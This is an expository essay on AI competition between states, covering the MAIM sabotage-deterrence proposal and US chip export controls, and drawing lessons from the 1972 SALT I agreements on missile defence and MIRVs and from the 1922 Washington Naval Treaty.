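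Faster research can turn the same lead in time into a much larger lead in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research makes it double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. But the follower still reaches each level only six months after the leader. For the lead to last, the leader must use those months to pull further ahead or to stop the follower.

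Hendrycks and Khoja think the first state to develop advanced AI could gain a lasting advantage by using it to design weapons that disarm everyone else. Fearon disputes this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike, or defend perfectly against its weapons. This is because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power, in his view. Lonergan (2025) is similarly sceptical in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence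 for Deterrence*, and attributes much of the talk of transformation to hype.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that suggests a lead in AI could last. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate securely, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. A state that trails in AI might therefore have no equivalent of a small but sufficient nuclear arsenal. This is compatible with Fearon's argument, since a leader could gain a great deal in trade, intelligence and conventional war while nuclear weapons still protected its rivals from conquest.

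Leads in AI have been short so far. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending. Followers can therefore catch up with particular models quickly, but American companies still kept the overall lead for about three years. All of this happened before AI could carry out research without people, so it does not establish whether a lead would last after that.

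The first country to develop advanced AI may not benefit most from it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate gains, minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that developed advanced AI later could still overtake the first if it handled those problems even modestly better.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

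If a lead in AI could be decisive, rivals have good reason to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. Rivals might first secretly degrade the training of a model, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, each side would hold back. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, though the threat is to act before a rival succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards.

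*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions two precedents for sabotaging a rival's project: Allied sabotage of German nuclear work during the Second World War, and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It also states that a standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and was able to sabotage them.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that governments may not be able to see a rival's progress well enough to deter it. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph those. Development is spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. Spies close enough to see a rival's progress could also steal its methods, which would give the rival more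 reason to hide them.

Poor visibility would lead states to attack harmless projects and miss real threats. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service correctly flags 90% of the real bids but also flags 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, and miss five real bids. If a state sabotaged every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

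It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed the start of fully autonomous AI research as the trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work can rise gradually without any single step that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

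The MIRI essay's objection about the effectiveness of sabotage is harder to answer. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers whose training run is spoiled can go back to a saved copy, and operators can switch off machines before an attack spreads. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, and a government that expects either to dominate or to be dominated may accept a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that determined states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a state under threat has a strong reason to protect its projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain.

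Each side might then be tempted to attack early. A government that thinks its own project is close to success will expect an attack, and may strike the rival's project first. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs matter more here than what the technology can do, so a frightened government could attack even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

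Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but attribute the danger to the race itself. Without their plan, they argue, states would have the same fears and fewer ways to manage them. They recommend that rivals discuss red lines, agree on steps short of war and open data centres to some inspection. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the plan depend on the kind of negotiation that proponents of the necessity argument dismiss. The defence also weakens the case for racing. If a rival can tell that one side is about to win and can stop it, being ahead gives no permanent advantage. If the rival cannot stop it, a lead still gives the rival a reason to attack, and the attack may fail and widen the conflict.

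*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two researchers at the policy institute RAND, proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as hardened silos and submarines protected missiles in the Cold War. An enemy would then gain less by striking early. This follows Jervis's reasoning about secure retaliation. However, a rival could also see hardening as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise against extreme versions of it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint.

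### Chip controls as a way to keep a lead

The United States has so far tried to hold its lead by denying China chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, loosened the rules by replacing a presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition was that shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

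Ten months later the bureau reversed course and tightened its controls. The existing controls on shipments had not prevented Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. It covers companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

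National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their owner later begins renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion, although companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement by reporting their shipments.

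The rule could matter a good deal if the bureau enforces it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute (the chips and computing time used for AI) and smuggling another 7%. Investors seemed to believe that the rule would slow China and encourage it to replace American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reported that shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% the next day, while those of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

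Such controls give the leader more time but don't determine how it will use that time. They also give the follower its own limited period in which to act, since China may have better access to American chips today than it will next year. Beijing can apply pressure by restricting its exports of critical minerals. Under an informal bargain that had helped sustain a trade truce, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals.

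In a statement on 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks. Two days later Xi received President Trump warmly in Shenzhen, but they did not resolve the chip dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought China's priority was to stop controls from escalating further and advised Beijing not to restrict rare earths again. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and the trade truce on 10 January 2027.

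## Why the 1972 agreements limited missile defences but not multiple warheads

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union led in missile defence and the United States led in multiple warheads. The Soviet Union was building a defence against ballistic missiles around Moscow, and in August 1968 the United States first tested a missile carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. The two governments bargained over both technologies in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 they signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited missile defences. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

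### How each weapon justified the other

Missile defences of that period used large radars to track incoming warheads and guide nuclear-armed interceptors. The simplest way to defeat such a defence was to send more warheads than it had interceptors. A defence with 100 interceptors that never miss could stop 100 missiles with one warhead each, but it could not stop all 102 warheads from 34 missiles carrying three each. Engineers called warheads that shared a missile in this way multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, traces the American programme to January 1965, when President Johnson approved it partly as a precaution against Soviet defences.

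In June 1969, the Soviet Union was testing a missile whose three warheads fell in a cluster, a simpler design than American MIRVs. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from that month, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that one large American interceptor could destroy all three. A single interceptor could not destroy all the warheads from an American missile with MIRVs.

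MIRVs in turn gave the United States a reason to build defences, because Soviet MIRVs might one day destroy American missiles in their silos. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system that would at first protect two missile bases. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that Safeguard would help. It calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at American silos, while Safeguard would have only a few hundred interceptors.

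Some American officials even wanted the Soviet Union to keep a missile defence, because it justified American multiple warheads (MIRVs). David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets had a missile defence around Moscow.

### Why MIRVs reward striking first

Suppose each of two sides has 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, a side that fires 50 missiles at 50 silos destroys 40 on average, so it uses more missiles than it destroys.

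If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos. Both will miss 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the attack destroys 96 silos on average. It needs 200 warheads, which 67 missiles can carry.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 50 | 67 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 40 | 96 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 50 | 99 |
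| Warheads the defender has left | 60 | 12 |

A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one other missile, so an attacker using such missiles cannot destroy more than it fires. With *n* warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, each missile fired destroys 0.48*n* enemy missiles on average, which is more than one when *n* is three or more. Because both sides can do this calculation, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it would much rather not fight.

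The example exaggerates the danger, because it leaves out bombers and submarines and because twelve surviving warheads could still destroy twelve cities. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky described making the point about bombers and submarines to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser (GBH, *Interview with Wolfgang Panofsky*, 1986). In April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that with early warning, the defender's silos might be empty by the time the attacker's warheads arrived (National Security Archive, *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT*, 1973). But a government that relies on launching in time has only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war.

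Missile defences make the problem worse. A system with 100 interceptors could not stop an attack by all 300 of the other side's warheads, but it might stop the 12 that survived a first strike. In a March 1970 memorandum, since published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials argued that the United States would keep a survivable force if both sides banned MIRVs and held defences to a very low level.

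### Why both governments limited missile defence

In December 1966 President Johnson proposed talks on freezing both offensive and defensive weapons, and in June 1967 he pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for such talks when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin kept changing the subject. He had no authority from the Politburo to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles before they negotiated. Johnson then approved a limited American missile defence called Sentinel, which Nixon later turned into Safeguard.

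By 1970 Soviet leaders had decided that a race in missile defences was not in their interest, according to the National Security Archive. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) attributes much of their interest in talks to the fear that such a race would also speed up the competition in missiles. American arguments may have helped persuade them, but since Glassboro the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missiles, and the United States had begun preparing to build a defence of its own.

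The American Safeguard system was expensive, and many scientists doubted its value. In June 1970, four scientists who advised Kissinger, including Panofsky, told him that a complete ban on missile defences was the cheapest and most stable option, and probably the quickest to negotiate. Opponents in the Senate had come within one vote of stopping Safeguard in August 1969, when Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Richard Perle, an aide to Senator Henry Jackson at the time of the vote, later said that the system would never have passed without Jackson's management (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *Interview with Richard Perle*, 1987).

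Missile defences were also fairly easy to monitor. Their radars were enormous and took years to build, so each side could look for them with its own satellites. The Pentagon still worried that the Soviet Union might secretly adapt its many anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads, and it cited that risk as a reason to keep MIRVs. But the treaty's later history suggests that a large violation would be hard to hide. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts that the United States accused Moscow in 1983 of breaking the treaty with a radar near Krasnoyarsk. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989.

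In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to one system around its capital. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviet delegation to refuse, but it quickly agreed because the offer let the Soviet Union keep the system it already had around Moscow. The White House then backed away from the offer because the American system, Safeguard, protected missile bases and not Washington. In January 1971 Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system while the United States built three sites to defend missiles.

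The two governments also disagreed about the order of the agreements. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how the Soviets proposed in December 1970 to limit defences first and leave offensive weapons for later, which would have let Moscow keep modernising its missiles. Kissinger insisted on limiting both together because he wanted to use defences as leverage against the growing Soviet missile force. The two sides compromised in May 1971 on a treaty limiting defences, along with some limits on offensive weapons. When Semenov explored a complete ban on defences that July, Nixon refused to reopen the question.

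The treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the treaty as one that people with quite different aims could support.

### Why MIRVs stayed out of the agreements

The easiest way to verify a ban on MIRVs was to watch for flight tests, which radars and satellites could detect. Once testing had ended, only an inspector at the silo could tell a missile with several warheads from a missile with one. The State Department's March 1970 memorandum judged that Moscow would almost certainly refuse such inspections. Time's *SALT*, written when American MIRVs were nearly operational, predicted that the Soviets would delay serious bargaining until they had caught up.

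There was therefore little time. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. At that month's National Security Council meeting, Nixon asked why the country should not stop testing for a year. Wheeler answered that the military was not yet satisfied with its own design, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency and would lead the delegation, asked whether both countries would be better off in ten years with MIRVs, and thought both would be worse off.

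Smith wanted to propose that both sides halt new missile launchers, MIRVs and missile defences together. Nixon called the idea a gimmick and later forbade Smith to offer it. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, that called for both sides to suspend offensive and defensive deployments immediately. But the resolution was not binding, and Congress continued to fund MIRVs.

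In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) asked officials to prepare four negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs. The American proposal that April would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation responded with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections. Each proposal favoured the side that made it. Under the American terms, the United States could have kept building a weapon that the Soviet Union could not test. The Soviet terms would have let Moscow test until it caught up, and the United States had no good way to check what Soviet factories were making.

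There is strong evidence that the White House expected Moscow to refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) lists further American conditions, including inspections of anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. It also quotes Kissinger writing in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

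Kissinger's staff gave a different explanation in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). They argued that the United States had tried to limit testing and deployment because these were the easiest activities to check, and that the Soviet counterproposal amounted to a rejection. This is a fair objection to the Soviet terms, but it does not explain why Washington would not improve its own. Raymond Garthoff, the delegation's executive secretary, said in GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff* (1986) that the delegation had asked only to add a production ban to the American proposal, leaving the inspections in place, and that the White House refused.

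It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. Garthoff said senior Soviet officials later told him they thought their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though a ban would have left the United States as the only country with a tested MIRV. But they were speaking in hindsight, and the Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs at Helsinki. By the summer of 1970 the Americans had finished their main tests, so a ban on flight tests alone would have been harder for Moscow to accept. Smith and his colleagues kept trying for a ban on tests, production and deployment, but the White House would not pursue it.

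Nixon and Kissinger also believed that MIRVs gave the United States an advantage it could keep. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more intercontinental missiles, 1,618 against 1,054 according to the official Pentagon history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. But the United States had more warheads. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals at about 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads on land- and sea-based missiles. That month Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage, and that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement's five years.

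### What became of the American lead

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them the next year. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. American officials had known this from the start, and Packard told the June 1969 meeting that Soviet missiles could carry twice as much weight as American ones.

By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could put the United States at a disadvantage. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Kissinger, 1973) gave Nixon options that included a freeze that would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Kissinger proposed this to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in May, and Brezhnev rejected it outright. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed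 to put it forward".

Later limits had to allow more Soviet missiles with MIRVs. Some American officials proposed holding the Soviet Union to 360 intercontinental missiles with MIRVs. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger wrote that Washington had thought a limit of 1,000 intolerable in 1974, but that the Soviets later exceeded it and the SALT II treaty set the ceiling at 1,200. He blamed the missed agreement on a weakened president and a divided government. Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in November 1974 to limit each side to 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs, but that limit came too late to keep American silos safe.

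On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983, he explained that MIRVs had been the only new offensive programme with funding, that his colleagues had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten silos, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban. But Smith's agency had warned about Soviet MIRVs in 1969, and Kissinger himself had described the danger to Nixon in July 1970. Panofsky, who had discussed MIRVs with Kissinger at the time, doubted that he had missed the danger.

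By the 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 heavy missiles, each able to carry ten warheads. The total of 3,080 warheads was nearly three for every American silo and close to the 3,200 that the arms control agency had predicted in 1969. American submarines could still retaliate, so this never gave Moscow a safe first strike. But the United States had kept its lead in deployed multiple warheads for only a few years, and the Soviet Union then gained more from the technology because its missiles were larger.

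### The MIRV ban that failed and the end of the ABM Treaty

SALT I failed to limit multiple warheads (MIRVs). Two decades later, in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. Russia's parliament delayed until 2000 and then made its approval depend partly on the survival of the ABM Treaty.

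In *The ABM* (1998), the Heritage Foundation argued that the ABM Treaty had been obsolete since the Soviet Union collapsed and that it left American civilians exposed. Heritage also argued that even a limited defence would add to stability, because an attacker could not be sure of destroying every retaliatory weapon. This argument works for interceptors that protect missile silos, but a defence of the whole country may also stop the few weapons that a rival has left after a first strike.

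*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes an administration convinced that national missile defence was essential to protecting American territory. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which never came into force.

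Defenders of the ABM Treaty had argued that it prevented a race in missile defences and removed one reason to build more warheads. Events since the United States withdrew in 2002 support them only in part. The United States built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the treaty had allowed at a single site, though the treaty had forbidden using them to defend the whole country. The number of deployed American and Russian warheads continued to fall for years. But Russia kept multiple warheads on its land-based missiles, and in March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade American defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

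American plans in 2026 go much further than those 44 interceptors. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the system now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the country from Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller powers. It would include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty banned. In May 2025 Trump estimated the cost at 175 billion dollars and said the system would be working in about three years. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative raised similar hopes in 1983.

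### When a limit is still possible

The MIRV talks suggest that governments should limit a weapon before its first successful series of tests. Before then, each side could have checked that the other was obeying a ban by watching for test flights, and neither would have had a finished weapon that the other lacked. Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal for a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb would also have relied on detecting tests.

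Governments can sometimes still agree to limit a weapon after it has been tested. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences after Soviet construction had started, because radars and launch sites remained visible and neither side had yet built much. Such limits depend on whether each side can still observe the steps the other has yet to take. The steps they could observe were flight tests for MIRVs, and construction and deployment for missile defence.

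Two technologies in one negotiation are weak evidence for a general rule. The countries, the leaders and most of the negotiators were the same, which helps the comparison, but MIRVs and missile defences differed in more than timing.

| In 1970 | Missile defence | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| Country ahead | Soviet Union | United States |
| What a rival could observe | Radars and launch sites | Flight tests, but not warheads on deployed missiles |
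| Confidence that it would work | Low among many scientists | High |
| Position of Congress | Nearly stopped the money | Paid for it but asked for a mutual halt |

Any of these differences might explain the result. The two outcomes were also linked, because the Pentagon could accept limits on American defences more easily while it had MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet defences. Someone who believes that technology drives arms races could reply that governments simply kept MIRVs because they worked and gave up missile defences because they did not.

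That reply explains much of what happened, but it leaves out the White House's decisions. Nixon asked about stopping the tests while there was still time, and his own arms control agency had a proposal ready, but he would not let the agency find out how Moscow would respond.

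## What rivals want from an agreement, from the 1922 naval treaty to the 2026 three-power summit

Anyone who argues that a rival will build a weapon whatever we do is assuming that no agreement could serve the rival better. Whether that is true depends on what the rival wants, and governments have wanted very different things from arms control.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer traces the different aims of arms control to beliefs about what causes war. People who blame arms makers, armed forces and the attitudes they spread want disarmament. People who blame weapons that favor the attacker want stability, and people who blame aggressive states want agreements that give peaceful states an advantage.

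| Aim | What an agreement should do | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Shrink arsenals and the institutions behind them | Until deeper cuts replace it |
| Stability | Limit weapons that reward attack and allow defensive ones | Permanently |
| Advantage | Hold back the dangerous state | Until competing again looks more favourable |

Two rivals that both want an advantage can still reach an agreement, because each may gain something different from the same terms or expect them to work in its favour later. Maurer adds that one government may trick the other, or that a weak leader may accept poor terms because a treaty is popular at home.

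His main case is the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could, but Congress would not pay for many sites. They wanted to hold the Soviet Union to a similar level until Congress changed its mind. Gerard Smith's arms control agency thought missile defences dangerous and wanted to limit them for good. The treaty suited both groups because it had no end date, but allowed research and let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament also came to support the treaty as a basis for deep cuts in offensive weapons.

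Maurer claims that successful agreements have generally served several aims at once. A detailed study of one treaty is weak evidence for this, and historians can find several purposes in almost any document in hindsight. Still, the case shows that rivals can agree to limit a weapon without agreeing on why.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, but afterwards they were planning battleships against one another. In 1916 Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships and had similar guns but thinner armour. Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, and by 1921 nearly a third of its government's budget was going to the navy. Britain was deep in debt but ordered four large battlecruisers in October 1921.

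US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. The delegates had expected a speech of welcome. Hughes also listed the ships that each country should scrap. The United States would give up 30, including 15 under construction on which it had already spent more than 300 million dollars. Altogether the three navies would scrap 66 ships.

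Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, treats arms control as a form of competition in which great powers try to lock in their strengths. One lesson she draws from the Washington conference is that agreements often confirm decisions governments have already made, since tight budgets were limiting all three building programmes before the conference met. Congress might never have paid to finish Hughes's ships, but the treaty also ended construction that was well advanced. The American battleship *Washington* was about three quarters complete when the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

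Hughes proposed that Japan have 60% of the American tonnage, but Japan asked for 70%. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, too small to attack with confidence, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as large.

Hughes knew how far Japan would compromise because a secret American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's cables. On 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates they could fall back to 60% in exchange for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 60% and got it. The United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong, and Japan did the same for Formosa and several other islands. The freeze did not cover Hawaii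 or Singapore.

Hughes learned from the code-breakers what Japan would accept, which governments seldom know about a rival. Their work probably improved the American terms, but the agreement did not depend on it, because Tokyo had decided to accept 60% if it had to. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the delegation, reasoned that Japan could not afford to fight the United States, the only country able to lend it the money for a war.

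The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship under construction.

These terms served all three of Maurer's aims. Navies scrapped ships and governments saved money. The United States kept a larger fleet than Japan, while Japan gained a strong position in its own region. An American fleet would have to cross nearly 5,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to Manila and would find no major base there. The distance also made the Pacific more stable, because neither navy could easily attack the other near its home waters.

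### What the treaty delayed and what it failed to prevent

France refused to limit the total tonnage of submarines and smaller surface ships. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not the number a country could build. The major navies responded by building cruisers up to the size limit. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927, and the London Naval Treaty set some in 1930. The Washington treaty also let navies turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

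Many Japanese officers considered the 60% limit dangerous and humiliating. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London treaty over the objections of the naval staff, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot him. The army seized Manchuria the following year, and opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

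The 1922 treaty postponed the battleship race for about fifteen years, and neither the United States nor Japan laid down another battleship until 1937. The Depression would have stopped some of the construction anyway, but the United States could have afforded to keep building during the prosperous 1920s.

The treaty did not change what Japanese leaders wanted in China, and it did not prevent war. Péczeli adds that it encouraged wishful thinking in Washington and London. Both governments expected further agreements and did not build as many ships as the treaty allowed, which left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. The treaty probably made this neglect easier to justify, though it did not require it. Japan also secretly exceeded some of the limits.

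For more than a decade, a rival stopped building the weapon that mattered most to it, on condition that the others stopped too. Kato's expectation that Japan would lose an unlimited race suggests why. Péczeli concludes that governments weigh each other's capacity to produce weapons as well as their existing weapons, and a government that expects to win a race has less reason to end it.

### Political change as an opening for talks

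Changes in Japanese politics destroyed the naval treaties, but Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval makes arms control agreements more likely on average. New leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest make a state's rivals less sure what it will do. Governments that had been cooperating informally may then want a written agreement, usually with little monitoring beyond self-reporting. Those that had been sure the other side would cheat may decide an agreement is worth the risk if it includes strong monitoring.

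The payoffs used earlier show why monitoring matters in a risky agreement. Mutual restraint was worth 3 and an arms race 1. Suppose that a government that refrains while its rival cheats gets −8, and that it gives the rival a 50% chance of complying. Signing is then worth −2.5 on average, so the government should refuse. If monitoring exposed cheating early enough to raise the −8 to 0, signing would be worth 1.5, more than an arms race. But even with monitoring, signing is worth only 0.3 to a government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat, so the government also needs enough confidence that the rival will comply.

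Vaynman begins with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At a meeting with President Reagan on 10 September 1987, his advisers argued about how much verification to demand, because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials also had doubts. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had studied Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the midterm elections. The two leaders signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States.

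A simpler explanation is that Gorbachev wanted cuts and Reagan accepted them. Vaynman's argument better explains why American officials went ahead even though they could not be sure of Gorbachev's intentions. It is less useful for predicting agreements, because governments change often and most of those changes do not lead to a treaty.

### The sceptics' case

A change of leaders may also leave a rival's goals unchanged. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that this is the problem with Russia and China. American officials use "stability" to mean preserving an international order that the United States largely built. Russia and China want to replace that order and are building weapons to do so. Limits that made the existing order safer would defeat the purpose of their build-ups, so he thinks neither government will accept meaningful ones.

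Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, believes the United States has made this mistake before. American officials expected the 1972 limits on missile defence to discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but its greatest build-up of missiles able to attack American silos came afterwards. Moscow also repeatedly broke its agreements, including the INF Treaty, while Washington kept to them. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain, for example, but does not need one. Trachtenberg still favours talking to Russia and China, though he expects the talks to reveal more disagreements than they resolve.

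Japan in the 1930s fits this account well. Its leaders kept to the naval limits while these suited them and abandoned the limits when they turned to conquest. States have also cheated on agreements, so an agreement with a hostile state must be worth having even if that state may later break it.

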